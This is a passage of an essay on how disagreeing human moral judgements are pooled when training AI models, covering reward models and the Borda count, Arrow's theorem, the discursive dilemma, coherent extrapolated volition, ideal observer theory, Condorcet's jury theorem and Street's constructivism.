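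A program then uses these probabilities to choose an answer. It calls the practice good in about a third of its replies if it draws at random in proportion to them, and never if it always picks the most likely answer. Many programs do something in between, raising each probability to the power 1/T, where T is called the temperature, and rescaling the results to add up to 1. At a temperature of 0.5, the 33.25% becomes 0.3325² / (0.3325² + 0.6675²), or about 20%. Two products built on the same network can therefore give different pooled answers.

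### Pairwise choices and the Borda count

Reward models usually learn from pairwise choices, in which a rater sees two responses and picks one. The network gives each response x a score u(x) and predicts that a rater will choose x over y with probability

exp(u(x)) / (exp(u(x)) + exp(u(y)))

Training adjusts the scores until the predictions fit the choices as well as possible. The formula suits one person who sometimes picks the worse response by mistake. Developers apply it to many people who disagree, and the network's input doesn't identify who made each choice.

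Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023) proved in *Distributional Preference Learning* that scores fitted to conflicting judgements rank the options as a Borda count does. This voting rule ranks options by how often people prefer them to the alternatives.

At the best fit, each option's predicted number of wins equals its actual number, because if the predictions gave an option too few wins, raising its score would improve the fit. If every pair comes up equally often, an option with a higher score also has more predicted wins. The option with the most actual wins therefore has the highest score.

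Suppose five people consider what to do if they learn that a friend is having an affair. They can tell the friend's partner (a), urge the friend to confess (b) or say nothing (c). Three rank the options a, b, c, and two rank them b, c, a. A majority of three to two prefers a to both b and c. In a Borda count, each person gives two points to their first choice, one to their second and none to their last.

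| Option | Points from the three | Points from the two | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| a: tell the partner | 6 | 0 | 6 |
| b: urge the friend to confess | 3 | 4 | 7 |
| c: say nothing | 0 | 2 | 2 |

Option b wins, although most of the group prefers a. A reward model fitted to everyone's pairwise choices would predict that 58% of the group prefers b to a, when only 40% does.

If the developers never ask about saying nothing, a beats b by three votes to two, so the learned order reverses even though nobody has changed their mind about a or b. Adding a fourth option that everyone ranks just below c instead increases b's lead over a from one point to three. A reward model's ranking of two responses therefore depends partly on which other responses the developers included.

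b could still be the right answer. It is a reasonable compromise, because nobody ranks it last, whereas two of the five rank a last. But developers who fit a reward model in the usual way favour this kind of compromise over the majority's choice, perhaps without knowing it.

The Borda count also gives people a reason to misreport their views, as Siththaranjan and colleagues point out. The three who favour telling the partner could pretend to think saying nothing is better than urging a confession. The totals would then be 6 for a, 4 for b and 5 for c, and their favourite would win. Borda is said to have replied that he intended his scheme for honest people (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, *Arrow’s Theorem*, 2014). Raters who understand how a reward model works can thus widen the report gap to influence the result.

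Pairwise choices also leave out how strongly people feel. Siththaranjan and colleagues imagine a chatbot that advises students on applying to college and can mention the Pell Grant, an American grant for students from poor families. Suppose 80% of users are well off and rate an answer 0.5 if it mentions the grant and 0.6 if it doesn't. The other 20% are poor and rate it 1 if it does and 0 if it doesn't. The average rating is 0.60 with the grant and 0.48 without it, but 80% of users choose the answer without it. A network trained on ratings would learn to mention the grant, while one trained on choices would learn to leave it out.

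Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that no method can always recover the order of the average ratings from comparisons alone, even with unlimited data. The order inferred from comparisons does match the order of the average ratings when people's ratings vary around the average in the same way for every option. The grant doesn't meet this condition, because poor students care about it far more than they care about most of the advice.

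### What Arrow's theorem rules out

When the three people in the affair example misreport their views, they change only the positions of b and c. All five people still rank a and b as before, but the pooled order of a and b reverses. Majority votes on each pair avoid this problem, but they can produce a cycle. If one person ranks three options a, b, c, another ranks them b, c, a and a third ranks them c, a, b, then majorities prefer a to b, b to c and c to a, so no option is best.

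The economist Kenneth Arrow proved that every rule for combining rankings of three or more options has some such defect. No rule can meet all of these conditions:

- It works for every combination of rankings that people might have.
- It always produces a ranking, possibly with ties, and never a cycle.
- If everyone ranks x above y, the pooled ranking does too.
- No one person's strict preferences always prevail.
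- The pooled order of x and y depends only on how people rank x against y.

The Borda count breaks the last condition, and majority voting on pairs breaks the second. A developer who wants one ranking of many responses has to give up at least one of the five.

The theorem doesn't apply to a question with two possible answers, such as whether a practice is good, where majority voting meets every condition. It also matters less when people's rankings follow a common pattern. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes "single-peaked" preferences, where the options lie along one line and each person likes an option less the further it is from their favourite. If an odd number of people have such preferences, majority voting never produces a cycle. The five people in the affair example fit this description, since the options run from the most intrusive to the least. Majority voting ranks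 the options a, b, c.

Arrow also assumed that people supply only rankings. If they grade each option instead, a rule that orders options by their median grade satisfies all five conditions. But the grades have to mean roughly the same thing to everyone. If one rater's "acceptable" is another's "good", the grades may carry no more information than rankings, and a similar impossibility result may apply. Measuring how strongly each person feels doesn't solve the problem unless we can compare those strengths between people.

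The theorem also doesn't show that moral disagreement makes pooled verdicts meaningless. If people's verdicts would converge under ideal conditions, any rule that respects unanimity would give the verdict they share. A network that reports how many people hold each ranking doesn't need to produce a single ranking.

### Verdicts that no coherent person holds

A different problem arises when questions are logically connected. Suppose three judges agree that an act is wrong if and only if it is harmful and the person affected did not consent. They consider a man who posted a video of his friend's drunken speech.

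| | Harmful? | Done without consent? | Wrong? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge 1 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Judge 2 | Yes | No | No |
| Judge 3 | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

Each judge is consistent, but the majority verdicts are that posting the video was harmful, that the friend did not consent, and that posting it was not wrong. Together, these verdicts contradict the rule that all the judges accept. Philosophers call this the discursive dilemma.

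List and Pettit (2002), in *Aggregating Sets of Judgments*, showed that the problem extends beyond majority voting. They considered rules that accept any combination of coherent views, treat everyone equally, and use the same method to decide each question, based only on people's answers to that question. They proved that no such rule always produces a complete and consistent set of answers.

A group can avoid this inconsistency by voting on only some of the questions. If it votes on harm and consent and derives its conclusion from the results, it will conclude that posting the video was wrong. If it votes only on whether the act was wrong, it will conclude that it wasn't. List and Pettit give an example in which the first method has an odd result. Three employees consider giving up a pay rise to buy safety equipment. They will favour this if, and only if, they believe the danger is serious,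 the equipment is effective and the loss is bearable. Each rejects a different one of these claims, so all three oppose the sacrifice. But two of the three accept each claim, so the group will approve the sacrifice if it votes on the claims separately.

A group can also avoid contradictions by leaving some questions open. List and Pettit report that if a group votes on k connected questions and accepts only answers with more than (k − 1)/k of the votes, the accepted answers can't contradict each other. For the three questions about the video, an answer needs more than two thirds of the votes. Two judges out of three are not enough, so the group reaches no verdict.

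The same contradiction can arise in training data if developers collect labels for harm, consent and wrongness separately and keep only the majority label for each. A network that reproduces these labels perfectly will also reproduce the contradiction, so the reasons in its output will support the opposite of its verdict. Developers can avoid this by keeping the share of judges who gave each answer. They can then report without contradiction that 67% of the judges find the act harmful, 67% find that the friend did not consent and 33% find the act wrong. But the contradiction returns if a program picks the most likely answer to each question.

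### Idealizing before or after pooling

A theory that defines goodness by what people would endorse has to specify whether to idealize each person and then pool the results, or to pool people's present views and then idealize the outcome. The example of the three judges shows that the order can matter. Suppose idealization only removes inconsistencies. All three judges are already consistent, so idealizing them changes nothing, and a vote then gives "not wrong". Pooling first gives the inconsistent set in the last row of the table. Keeping the premises and changing the conclusion makes that set consistent and gives "wrong". Keeping the conclusion and dropping a premise would also make it consistent, so consistency alone doesn't determine which change to make.

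The result can also depend on whether we inform people before or after we combine their judgements. Imagine that three people would each condemn a chemical plant if its chance of a serious accident were above some limit. Their limits are 1%, 5% and 30%. The true chance is 10%, but none of them knows it. If we tell them, two of the three will condemn the plant. If we instead average their limits first, we get an imaginary person with a limit of 12%, who would accept the plant on learning the true figure.

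The order of idealizing and pooling makes no difference in some simple cases, such as when idealization raises everyone's rating by the same amount and pooling takes the average. But people learn different things from the same facts, and many pooling rules discard the information needed to predict their responses. In the running example, idealizing everyone and then taking a majority vote gives "good", since 78% would endorse the practice. A developer who starts with the corpus's majority label has only "not good", with no record of who disagreed or why.

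The best-known proposal to idealize before combining is coherent extrapolated volition. *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (Yudkowsky, 2004) proposes it as the goal that a very powerful AI should pursue on humanity's behalf. The AI would work out what each person would want "if we knew more, thought faster, were more the people we wished we were". It would then act where these extrapolated wishes agree.

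Yudkowsky would weigh preferences by their strength and clarity as well as by how many people hold them, so a strong and clear preference of 10% of humanity could override a weak and confused preference of 60%. The AI would need less agreement to prevent something than to bring it about. Yudkowsky had second thoughts about these rules before he published the essay, and left open whether the AI should start with them.

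Idealizing people's wishes and pooling them partly overlap in the proposal. Yudkowsky also wants to know what people would wish if they "had grown up farther together", because he thinks the AI should not extrapolate each person as if they lived alone. People would therefore influence one another during idealization, before anyone pooled their wishes. Deliberative polls do something similar on a much smaller scale, since participants discuss the issues before giving their final answers.

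People's extrapolated wishes might still conflict. In *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)*, Yudkowsky says the AI should leave matters alone where they do. For example, if nearly everyone would want to avoid extinction but people would still disagree about pizza toppings, the AI should prevent extinction and let people choose their own toppings. If hardly any wishes agreed, he would suspect a mistake in the method of extrapolation. He also expects a small group that strongly opposes cruelty to animals to prevail, since few people would gain much from the cruelty.

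A rule that gives weight to strong wishes can also give power to malicious people. In a note added in 2023, Yudkowsky accepts Thomas Cederborg's objection to a method of bargaining over conflicting wishes in which each person starts with an equal chance of becoming dictator and the group then negotiates something better. Suppose 1% of people want everyone else to suffer, and that this outcome is 100 times as bad for the others as the best outcome is good. If the other 99% would all choose the best outcome, the starting point is worth 0.99 × 1 − 0.01 × 100 = −0.01 to them. The 1% could then demand almost anything in return for giving up their chance. Idealizing people before combining their wishes solves this only if it also removes the malice.

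### One answer for a divided public

*The Pluralistic Moral Gap* (Russo, Röttger and colleagues, 2025) tests how well language models reproduce moral disagreement. Its dataset contains 1,618 dilemmas from a Reddit forum where people describe a personal conflict and ask whether they behaved badly, along with 51,776 judgements, about 32 per dilemma. The researchers asked each of ten models for as many judgements as people had given, then compared the shares of human and model judgements that found the behaviour acceptable.

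The best GPT models differed from people by 25 percentage points on average. The difference was small when nearly all the commenters agreed, but it rose to about 34 points when they were almost evenly split. On these dilemmas, even the best models often gave the same judgement again and again, usually "acceptable". Telling the models to answer as people of various ages and genders didn't help. Pooling judgements from several models reduced the average difference to 22 points.

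Some of the rise is arithmetic. A model that always gave the majority's verdict would be off by 5 points on a dilemma that split people 95 to 5, and by 45 points on one that split them 55 to 45. The result therefore shows that the models' answers vary too little, but it doesn't show that models understand contested cases less well. The comparison is also flawed because the commenters judged the original posts, while the models judged versions that another model had rewritten to hide their source.

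The models' reasons also varied less than people's. Russo and colleagues sorted the values mentioned in the explanations into 60 groups. The ten most common accounted for 81.6% of the models' mentions but 35.2% of people's. Autonomy alone made up 22.3% of the models' mentions, compared with 5.5% of people's. These models are now old, but the newer ones that Machidon and colleagues tested were also more alike in their reasons than people were.

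Training with a reward model can contribute to this uniformity. In the affair example, b scores only one point more than a, 7 to 6, but a system that simply maximizes the reward will advise everyone to urge the friend to confess. Developers usually limit this effect by penalizing the system for moving too far from the pretrained model.

A network can also represent disagreement that doesn't appear in its answers. Dillion and colleagues recovered some of this disagreement by asking models to estimate the spread of opinion, so at least part of it is lost when a model gives its own answer.

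### Keeping the disagreement or choosing the rule

Several proposals keep more of the disagreement during training. Siththaranjan and colleagues train a reward model to predict a range of scores rather than a single score for each response. They tested this on choices from two groups of raters, one asked to prefer helpful responses and the other harmless ones. When they trained the model on one group alone, differences between responses explained 89% or 77% of the variation in predicted scores, depending on the group. When they combined the groups without labelling which group made each choice, the figure fell to 53%, which showed that something was dividing the raters.

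They then used the range to make safer choices. Jailbreaks are prompts that trick a model into giving a harmful answer. An ordinary reward model trained on both groups scored the harmful answer higher for 25.1% of these prompts. A model that judged each response by the low end of its range did so for 13.4%, while its accuracy in picking the more helpful answer to ordinary prompts fell from 68.2% to 66.2%. But judging by the low end is also a way of combining judgements, and it favours whoever objects most strongly. This is sensible for dangerous requests, but it could let a few people block a practice that almost everyone endorses.

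Russo and colleagues' remedy changes the prompt. For each topic, they estimate how often people appeal to each value, draw a set of values at random in those proportions, and ask the model to judge with the drawn values in mind. This improved the match with human judgements by 64.3%. The method needs many people's explanations on the same topic, so it best suits questions that people have already discussed at length.

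In *Distortion of AI Alignment*, Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025) look for a better rule by comparing the distortion of different rules. They measure how much a person values a response as a utility from 0 to 1. Distortion is the highest average utility any system could achieve divided by the average utility the trained system delivers, so a distortion of 2 means that people get half the utility they could have had.

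Their model assumes that people choose more consistently when they care more. If a person values x more than y by an amount d, they pick x with probability 1 / (1 + exp(−βd)). With β at 5, someone who slightly prefers a response (d = 0.2) picks it 73% of the time, and someone with the strongest possible preference picks it 99% of the time. How consistently people choose therefore indicates how strong their preferences are. In the Pell Grant example, well-off students would choose the answer that mentions the grant in 38% of their comparisons, so it would win about half of all comparisons instead of a fifth.

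Some loss remains, because even a person who cares enormously can't choose an option more than 100% of the time. If each person makes only one comparison, the distortion of every method in the worst case is at least

(β/2) × (1 + exp(−β)) / (1 − exp(−β))

For β = 5, the minimum worst-case distortion is about 2.5, so there are populations for which any method would deliver only about 40% of the achievable average. The standard method does worse, with a worst-case distortion at least about twice this minimum when β is large. When the system must also stay close to the pretrained model, the distortion can grow exponentially with β, or without limit if developers choose the pairs for comparison in certain ways.

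An alternative called Nash learning from human feedback achieves the minimum even with that constraint. It looks for a system whose responses would win at least half of the comparisons against those of any rival system. In the affair example, that system would give response a, since a majority prefers it to each alternative. If majorities formed a cycle, the system would give each of the three responses a third of the time.

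These are worst cases and don't measure how much people lose in practice. The average can also be high while one group does badly, and *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment* (2026) extends guarantees of this kind to groups. More fundamentally, distortion measures an error about goodness only if goodness depends on average utility. The philosopher T. M. Scanlon, for one, refuses to add up different people's complaints.

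Revel and Pénigaud (2025), in *AI-Facilitated Collective Judgements*, doubt that there is a single correct rule. They argue that a group has no collective will apart from the procedures we use to represent it. Opinion polls treat a representative sample as a small copy of the public. Some online systems, such as the fact-checking service Community Notes, instead favour statements endorsed by people who usually disagree with each other. Revel and Pénigaud want developers to state such choices openly so that others can question them, and to treat the results as guidance, not binding decisions. A developer could follow this advice by publishing the results of several rules on the same data. In the affair example, this would show readers that the majority prefers a and the Borda count favours b.

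Kazeev and Phan (2026), in *Position*, object to targeting people's present preferences, whether developers pool them or preserve their diversity. They would first require AI to be competent, accurate, honest and law-abiding, which they think people want on reflection, and would allow diversity only within those limits. Part of their objection holds even if one rejects their list of requirements. In the running example, a network that output 33.25% would have no aggregation gap but would still be 44.75 points below the idealized share.

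## Which errors matter if goodness is what an ideal observer would approve

The gaps add up to the distance between a network's output and the idealized verdict, but not every gap is a mistake about what is good. Which gaps are mistakes of that kind depends on whose endorsement makes something good. On an ideal-observer theory, something is good because an imaginary judge would endorse it, and no actual person's verdict plays any part.

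### Firth's analysis

The philosopher Roderick Firth published the best-known version of the theory in "Ethical Absolutism and the Ideal Observer" (1952). According to his formula, which Ben-Moshe quotes in *A Defense of Modest Ideal Observer Theory*, applying a moral word to x means claiming that "any ideal observer would react to x in such and such a way". For "good", the reaction is approval. The claim is only about how an ideal observer would react, so no such observer has to exist.

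Firth's observer knows every fact except ethical ones. If it also knew which acts were right, it might approve of them for that reason, and the theory would be circular. In *Moral Agent and Impartial Spectator*, Harman (1986) compares this with the question in Plato's *Euthyphro* of whether the gods love good actions because they are good, or the actions are good because the gods love them. An ideal-observer theorist has to say that acts are good because the observer approves of them, so the observer must approve for some reason other than their goodness, such as their effect on people's lives.

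The philosopher Richard Brandt thought the observer needed to know only the relevant facts, those that could change its reaction. Firth answered that we would then need another observer, who knew everything, to tell us which facts those were (Jaśtal 2007, *Teoria idealnego obserwatora a problem relatywizmu*).

The observer also imagines every fact vividly. Campbell (2018), *The Benevolent Ideal Observer Theory*, quotes a passage in which Firth mentions the suggestion that people treat strangers worse than siblings largely because they can't picture strangers' joys and sorrows as well. Carlsmith's man who would rather buy a piano than save several lives knows the facts but can't imagine them vividly.

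The observer must also be disinterested and dispassionate, and these two conditions make them impartial. Firth calls a property "essentially particular" if no one can define it without a proper name or a word such as "I" or "this". Someone has a particular interest in a thing if they want it, believe it has such a property, and would want it less if they didn't believe this. A disinterested observer's reactions don't depend on such interests. A dispassionate observer has no emotions directed at particular individuals as such, such as jealousy or personal hatred.

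These definitions leave room for the observer to approve of some partiality. The observer can't favour a child because she is Ana, but it could approve of parents who put their own children first, because "the agent's own child" doesn't name anyone. Kawall (2006), in *On the Moral Epistemology of Ideal Observer Theories*, makes a similar point about people who favour those they love. A developer therefore can't assume that the 70% of people who endorsed helping a family member over a greater number of strangers were mistaken.

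Finally, the observer is consistent, so it does not react differently to the same case just because the wording has changed. In other respects, the observer is a normal human being.

### Smith's impartial spectator

The idea is much older than Firth. Harman traces it to the eighteenth-century philosophers Francis Hutcheson and David Hume, who modelled moral qualities on colours. A thing is red if it would look red to normal observers in good light, so something that looks orange in yellow light can still be red. Similarly, an act is right if impartial people who knew the facts would favour it, even if biased or uninformed people find it hateful.

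Adam Smith explained in *The Theory of Moral Sentiments* (1759) how people come to judge from such a standpoint. He thought we approve of someone's feelings when we imagine being in their situation and find that we would feel much the same. In Harman's example, we understand why a man is distraught over a scratched knee but don't sympathize, because we would be less upset in his place.

People know that others judge them in this way, and they want to deserve approval as well as receive it. But real bystanders may be misinformed or have something to gain. People therefore imagine a better judge, Smith's impartial spectator, who knows the facts and weighs everyone's interests "with the eyes of a third person".

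Firth kept the impartiality and gave his observer unlimited knowledge. He accepted that any plausible account of the observer would be "a partial description of God". Smith's spectator is much closer to an ordinary person and judges by sympathizing. Firth considered giving his observer love and compassion, but decided that these don't necessarily make someone a better judge. He thought they improve judgment only through the knowledge and disinterestedness that accompany them, which the observer already has.

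### Errors about goodness and faults in the evidence

On this theory, the idealization gap is an error about goodness itself. Someone who condemns a practice that every ideal observer would approve is wrong about the practice, just as someone who calls the red object orange is wrong about its colour. A whole society can make this kind of error. Smith thought the ancient Greeks were wrong to tolerate infanticide, which long custom had taught them to accept. If all of them had sincerely endorsed it, a network that learned from all their verdicts would have no report, sampling or aggregation gap, but it would still be wrong about infanticide.

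The other three gaps (misreporting, skewed sampling and poor pooling) matter only indirectly. No actual verdict or vote helps make a practice good, so verdicts are only evidence of how the ideal observer would react, much as thermometer readings are evidence of the temperature. The three gaps are faults in this evidence, and some of them do no harm.

Misreporting can even improve a developer's evidence about what is good. A manager who privately looks down on female applicants may praise equal treatment in public because he knows that a fair-minded person would expect it. His public statement is insincere, but it is probably closer to the ideal observer's reaction than his private opinion. A confidential survey that revealed his private opinion would give the developer worse evidence.

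A sample also does not have to represent the population. Suppose the observer would approve of the practice in the running example. Then 80% of group B hold the correct verdict, compared with 40% of group A, and a corpus written entirely by group B would be better evidence than a representative one. But a developer would need an independent reason to trust group B.

A good rule for pooling judgements is one that tends to produce the observer's reaction, whether or not it gives everyone an equal say. Arrow's condition that no one person's preferences always prevail therefore no longer serves a purpose, because if one judge were always right, the best rule would be to follow that judge.

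### When pooled verdicts are good evidence

Human verdicts may not be evidence of how an observer who knows everything would react. Kawall discusses a version of this worry from Geoffrey Sayre-McCord, a philosopher who writes on Hume, that people can't take up such a standpoint and may not even be able to anticipate reactions from it. Kawall replies that we can predict how a bat will react without being able to echolocate. Our predictions have to be reliable, not certain, and in most ordinary cases we know enough. We can be confident that the observer would react badly to torture. We have no reason to think that its reaction to a white lie depends on the weather on a distant planet, though it conceivably might.

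If individual judges are reliable, a majority can be more reliable still. The French mathematician Condorcet proved this in 1785 for questions with two possible answers, one of them correct. Suppose an odd number n of judges each have the same probability p of being right, and their errors are independent. The majority is right with probability

P = Σ C(n, k) pᵏ (1 − p)ⁿ⁻ᵏ, summed over every k greater than n/2

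where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k judges from n. With three judges and p = 0.6, all three are right with probability 0.6³ = 0.216, and exactly two are right with probability 3 × 0.6² × 0.4 = 0.432. The majority is therefore right 64.8% of the time, which is better than any one judge. With 101 judges it is right about 98% of the time, and the figure approaches 100% as the group grows.

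If p is below 0.5, the theorem implies that adding judges makes the majority less likely to be right. When each of the 101 judges is right with probability 0.4, the majority is right only about 2% of the time.

Shared bias is therefore worse than noise. The earlier estimate, from Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong's data, was that random instability puts 7.6% of answers on the wrong side of a person's settled view. If those settled views are right 60% of the time, the answers are right 58.5% of the time. With 101 judges, the majority is then right about 96% of the time, compared with 98% without the noise. With 201 judges it is right more than 99% of the time, so more data easily makes up for the noise. But if a false belief that everyone shares lowers each judge's chance of being right to 40%, more data makes the majority less likely to be right. With 1,001 judges, the chance of a correct majority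 is less than one in a billion.

Judges who are each right 60% of the time can still mislead as a group if they make the same mistakes. Suppose they are right 65% of the time on four questions out of five, but 40% of the time on the rest, because they have all heard the same false stories about those. The majority of a large group will be right on about 80% of questions, and adding more judges won't raise that share. Authors on the internet read and copy one another, so a billion words from them contain far fewer independent judgements than they seem to.

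Discussion also makes judges less independent, but it can still be worthwhile. The philosopher Marilyn Friedman recommends dialogue to expose bias, since other people may notice prejudices we can't see in ourselves. Kawall agrees that ideal-observer theorists should use such methods if they work. Raising p from 0.4 to 0.6 through conversation far outweighs the lost independence, provided the participants don't simply start repeating one another.

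In the running example, if the observer would approve of the practice, the share in favour at each stage is also the chance that a randomly drawn verdict is correct. The table shows the probability that most of 101 such verdicts are correct.

| Source of the verdicts | Share in favour | Chance of a correct majority |
|---|---|---|
| Held by the population | 56% | 89% |
| Expressed by the population | 47% | 27% |
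| Found in the corpus | 33.25% | less than 0.1% |

The report gap is only 9 points, but it moves the share from above half to below half, so a larger sample of expressed verdicts would increase confidence in the wrong answer. For a developer who relies on majorities, the size of a gap matters less than whether it changes which side has the majority.

A corpus of moral verdicts does not show whether those verdicts were more likely to be right than wrong. If 60% of them favour a practice, the practice may be good and each verdict may have had a 60% chance of being right, or the practice may be bad and each verdict may have had a 40% chance of being right. Telling these cases apart requires evidence about the judges, such as whether their verdicts change when they learn more or no longer have a stake in the answer.

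With such evidence, a developer could weight each judge's verdict by their reliability, which would be better than counting votes. Suppose an independent judge is right with probability p, whether the correct answer is yes or no. Their verdict then multiplies the odds in favour of the answer they give by p/(1 − p). This factor is 9 for a judge who is right 90% of the time and 1.5 for one who is right 60% of the time. One 90% judge therefore outweighs five 60% judges who all disagree with them (1.5⁵ ≈ 7.6), but not six (1.5⁶ ≈ 11.4). For a judge who is right 40% of the time, the factor is two thirds, so their approval of a practice is evidence against it.

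Ben-Moshe's discussion of John Newton, an English slave-ship captain who became an abolitionist, shows how one person's verdict can be better evidence than many people's. In a 1788 essay, Newton rejected the common claim that African parents often sold their own children. He had lived among Africans and had never heard of a case. He also asked readers to imagine being captives who had never seen the sea and feared that their captors would eat them. Newton's verdict on the slave trade was better evidence than the verdicts of many people who believed the story about the parents, because he knew more about the trade, could imagine what the captives went through and no longer profited from their sale.

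### Brandt's objection

Condorcet's theorem assumes that each question has a correct answer, but Brandt doubted that ideal observers would always supply one. Firth's formula describes how *any* ideal observer would react, yet two observers could meet all his conditions and still react in opposite ways. Jaśtal reports that Brandt appealed to research in anthropology and psychology, which suggested to him that people from different cultures might go on disagreeing even if they knew the same facts and had no personal stake.

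Firth replied that no such research could show that ideal observers would disagree. The people anthropologists study all lack some knowledge, have interests of their own or fail to understand others fully. A researcher would have to show that these defects can't explain all the disagreement we see, and nobody can remove the defects to check whether any disagreement remains.

But for the same reason, nobody can show that the defects do explain all of it. Jaśtal concludes that no argument in the exchange is decisive, because imagining an ideal observer's reactions always means extending our own ways of reacting.

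Jaśtal also discusses an example from the Polish philosopher Galewicz, the fear of death and suffering. An observer without these fears would hardly be human, and their strength presumably affects what someone thinks of, say, helping a patient in great pain to die. Firth's list doesn't specify how strong they should be. A theorist who chose a level would be making a moral decision, which is what the theory was supposed to explain.

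Jaśtal thinks Firth would answer that everyone with enough knowledge, imagination and impartiality would have these fears to the same, appropriate degree. This is plausible for fears that rest on mistakes, such as fear of a painless operation. It is harder to see why knowing everything would make a timid person and a bold one equally afraid of dying. Brandt seems to me more convincing on this point, though he can't prove that the difference would remain.

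Disagreement between ideal observers is just as much of a problem for Firth if it is merely possible, because neither observer has a fault that could explain it. By contrast, as *Ideal Disagreement* (2010) points out, a real thermometer whose reading differs from ours gives us a reason to doubt our own, while an imagined one doesn't.

If Brandt is right, a theorist has two options. The first is to keep Firth's "any" and accept that there is no fact about whether the practice is good if ideal observers would disagree about it. A network that confidently classifies the practice as either good or bad is then wrong. The second is to say that goodness is relative to kinds of observer. Brandt himself defended a relativist version of the theory.

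On the relativist version, the sampling gap leads to errors about goodness. Suppose bold observers would approve of a risky medical trial and timid ones would not. A network trained on a corpus written mostly by bold people gives everyone the answer that is true relative to bold observers. That answer is wrong for a timid user, and idealizing every author in the corpus would not correct it.

The aggregation gap also returns, because a single answer pooled from both kinds of people may not match what the ideal observer of either kind would approve. Condorcet's theorem no longer helps, because the judges are in effect answering different questions. Misreporting is still only a fault in the evidence, since what people say doesn't affect what an observer of their own kind, or Firth's observer, would approve.

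Firth's original theory avoids this result. *Absolutist-Dispositional Meta-Ethics and Genuine Moral Disagreement* (2022) defends it as an account of how people can really disagree about morality. On Firth's theory, two people who give opposite verdicts are making claims about the same observers, so they can't both be right, though they could be on the relativist version.

Ben-Moshe also cites an intermediate position, the philosopher Thomas Carson's suggestion that ideal observers might agree on some moral questions but not others. Ben-Moshe finds something similar in Smith, who thought that manners admired in Russia would seem barbarously rude at the French court, and that each country's manners might suit it. But a spectator who represents all of humanity limits what local standards can permit. A slaveholder may be impartial between slaveholders, but a fully impartial judge has to consider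 the slaves as well. On this view, a corpus that overrepresents slaveholders is only bad evidence about slavery, because the right answer is the same for everyone, whereas one that overrepresents the French can produce a real error about good manners in Russia.

### Whether "otherwise normal" lets the sample in

Knowledge, imagination and impartiality don't by themselves lead an observer to approve of anything. A being that knew everything but cared about nothing would have no reactions. Firth requires the observer to be otherwise normal, so its reactions come from ordinary human psychology.

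According to Jaśtal, defenders of the theory seem to assume that a normal person is an average one, whatever their culture or century. The average depends on who is in the population. Suppose most people are timid and a minority are bold, and would remain so after idealization. The normal observer is then timid, and the risky trial is bad. If bold people became the majority, the same trial would become good, although nothing about it had changed. Actual people's temperaments, rather than their verdicts, would therefore help determine what is good.

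Even so, the relevant group is the whole population, not the people who wrote a corpus. The sample matters only as evidence of what is normal. A developer who relies on text written mostly by educated Westerners may mistake the typical author for the typical human, but that is again a fault in the evidence.

A theorist could instead take "normal" to mean healthy or well functioning, which avoids counting people. But they would then have to say how much fear of death is healthy, which is hard to do without relying on a moral judgement.

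If Firth is right that ideal conditions would lead every human temperament to the same reaction, it doesn't matter which temperament counts as normal. If Brandt is right that their reactions could still differ, the choice of temperament can decide whether a practice is good, and so can the choice of whom to include in the population.

### What the 78% means

If the idealizing conditions are Firth's, everyone in the population has become an ideal observer. If ideal observers agree, the idealized share must be 0% or 100%, so the 78% in the running example is a sign that convergence has failed. For an ideal-observer theorist, that figure doesn't make the practice 78% good, or better than one that 70% would endorse.

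If the conditions were not quite ideal, because some people still lacked a fact or failed to imagine one, there may be a single right answer. The 78% is then evidence about that answer, of the kind Condorcet's theorem describes, and further idealization should move the figure toward 100%, or toward 0% if the majority shares a mistake. But if the conditions were fully ideal, Brandt was right about this practice, and at least two kinds of ideal observer disagree about it.

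The two kinds of observer need not correspond to the two groups. Of the 22% who would still reject the practice, 18 percentage points come from group A and 4 from group B, so both groups contain both kinds, and weighting the groups correctly would not separate them. A network that output 78% would match the idealized share exactly, and M − V would be zero, but no one could tell from that output whether the practice is good.

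## Which errors matter on constructivist accounts

Constructivists explain the truth of value judgements without Firth's imaginary judge. Depending on the kind of constructivism, a value judgement is true because it follows from a person's own values, from what it takes to be an agent, or from an agreement people would make. People's actual values can therefore be part of what makes something good, whereas for Firth they were only evidence of what is good.

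### Street's definition

Sharon Street's version starts from reasons. On her 2008 definition, which Guardo quotes in *Constructivism, Intersubjectivity, Provability, and Triviality*, a fact is a reason for someone to do something if and only if the judgement that it is one withstands scrutiny from the standpoint of that person's other judgements about reasons. According to *Applications in Metaethics* (2013), course notes on her work, Street equates valuing a thing with judging that one has reason to promote it, so the definition covers goodness too. In *What is Constructivism in Ethics and Metaethics?* (2010), she argues that this practical standpoint defines constructivism better than any procedure for reasoning does.

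Scrutiny of a person's judgements begins with means and ends. Suppose a woman judges that she has conclusive reason to get to Rome immediately, and the only way is to fly. She then has a reason to fly, even if she believes a train would get her there in time. *Constructivism and the Problem of Normative Indeterminacy* explains that, on Street's view, judging that you have reason to pursue an end includes judging that you have reason to take whatever means it requires.

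Cases in which a person's own judgements conflict are harder. *Applications in Metaethics* discusses Street's example of a person, here called Beth, who judges that she has conclusive reason to eat a bowl of chili and also to live a long and healthy life. She doesn't know that the chili contains peanuts, which would kill her. Street holds that the deeper judgement wins, and that depth depends on how strongly Beth holds a judgement and how central it is to everything else she values. An objection in the notes is that giving priority to depth is itself a value judgement, and Street's definition was supposed to avoid relying on value judgements. Street replies that the question is about Beth's reasons, and that Beth's deepest values are, in an important sense, who she is.

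The labels in a moral dataset usually don't record how strong or central each judgement is. If Beth marked both the chili and the long life as "good", a network could predict both labels perfectly, but the labels wouldn't show which judgement she should give up if the two conflict.

### When each person's values set the standard

Street is a Humean constructivist. Humeans hold that what a person has reason to do depends on the values they happen to have, which can differ between people. Idealizing someone's verdict means working out what their own values entail, given the facts. For example, a man may think that he has reason to treat a stranger worse because the stranger belongs to another group. He is mistaken if that judgement would not survive comparison with his other values.

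The idealization gap is therefore an error people make about what is good for themselves, but the population figure can hide how many people make it. In the running example, 56% of people endorse the practice now and 78% would do so under ideal conditions. These figures fit a case in which 22 of every 100 people would change from rejecting the practice to endorsing it, and nobody would change in the other direction. They also fit a case in which all 44 who now reject it would endorse it, and 22 of the 56 who now endorse it would reject it. The gap is 22 points in both cases, but 22 people are wrong about their own reasons in the first and 66 in the second.

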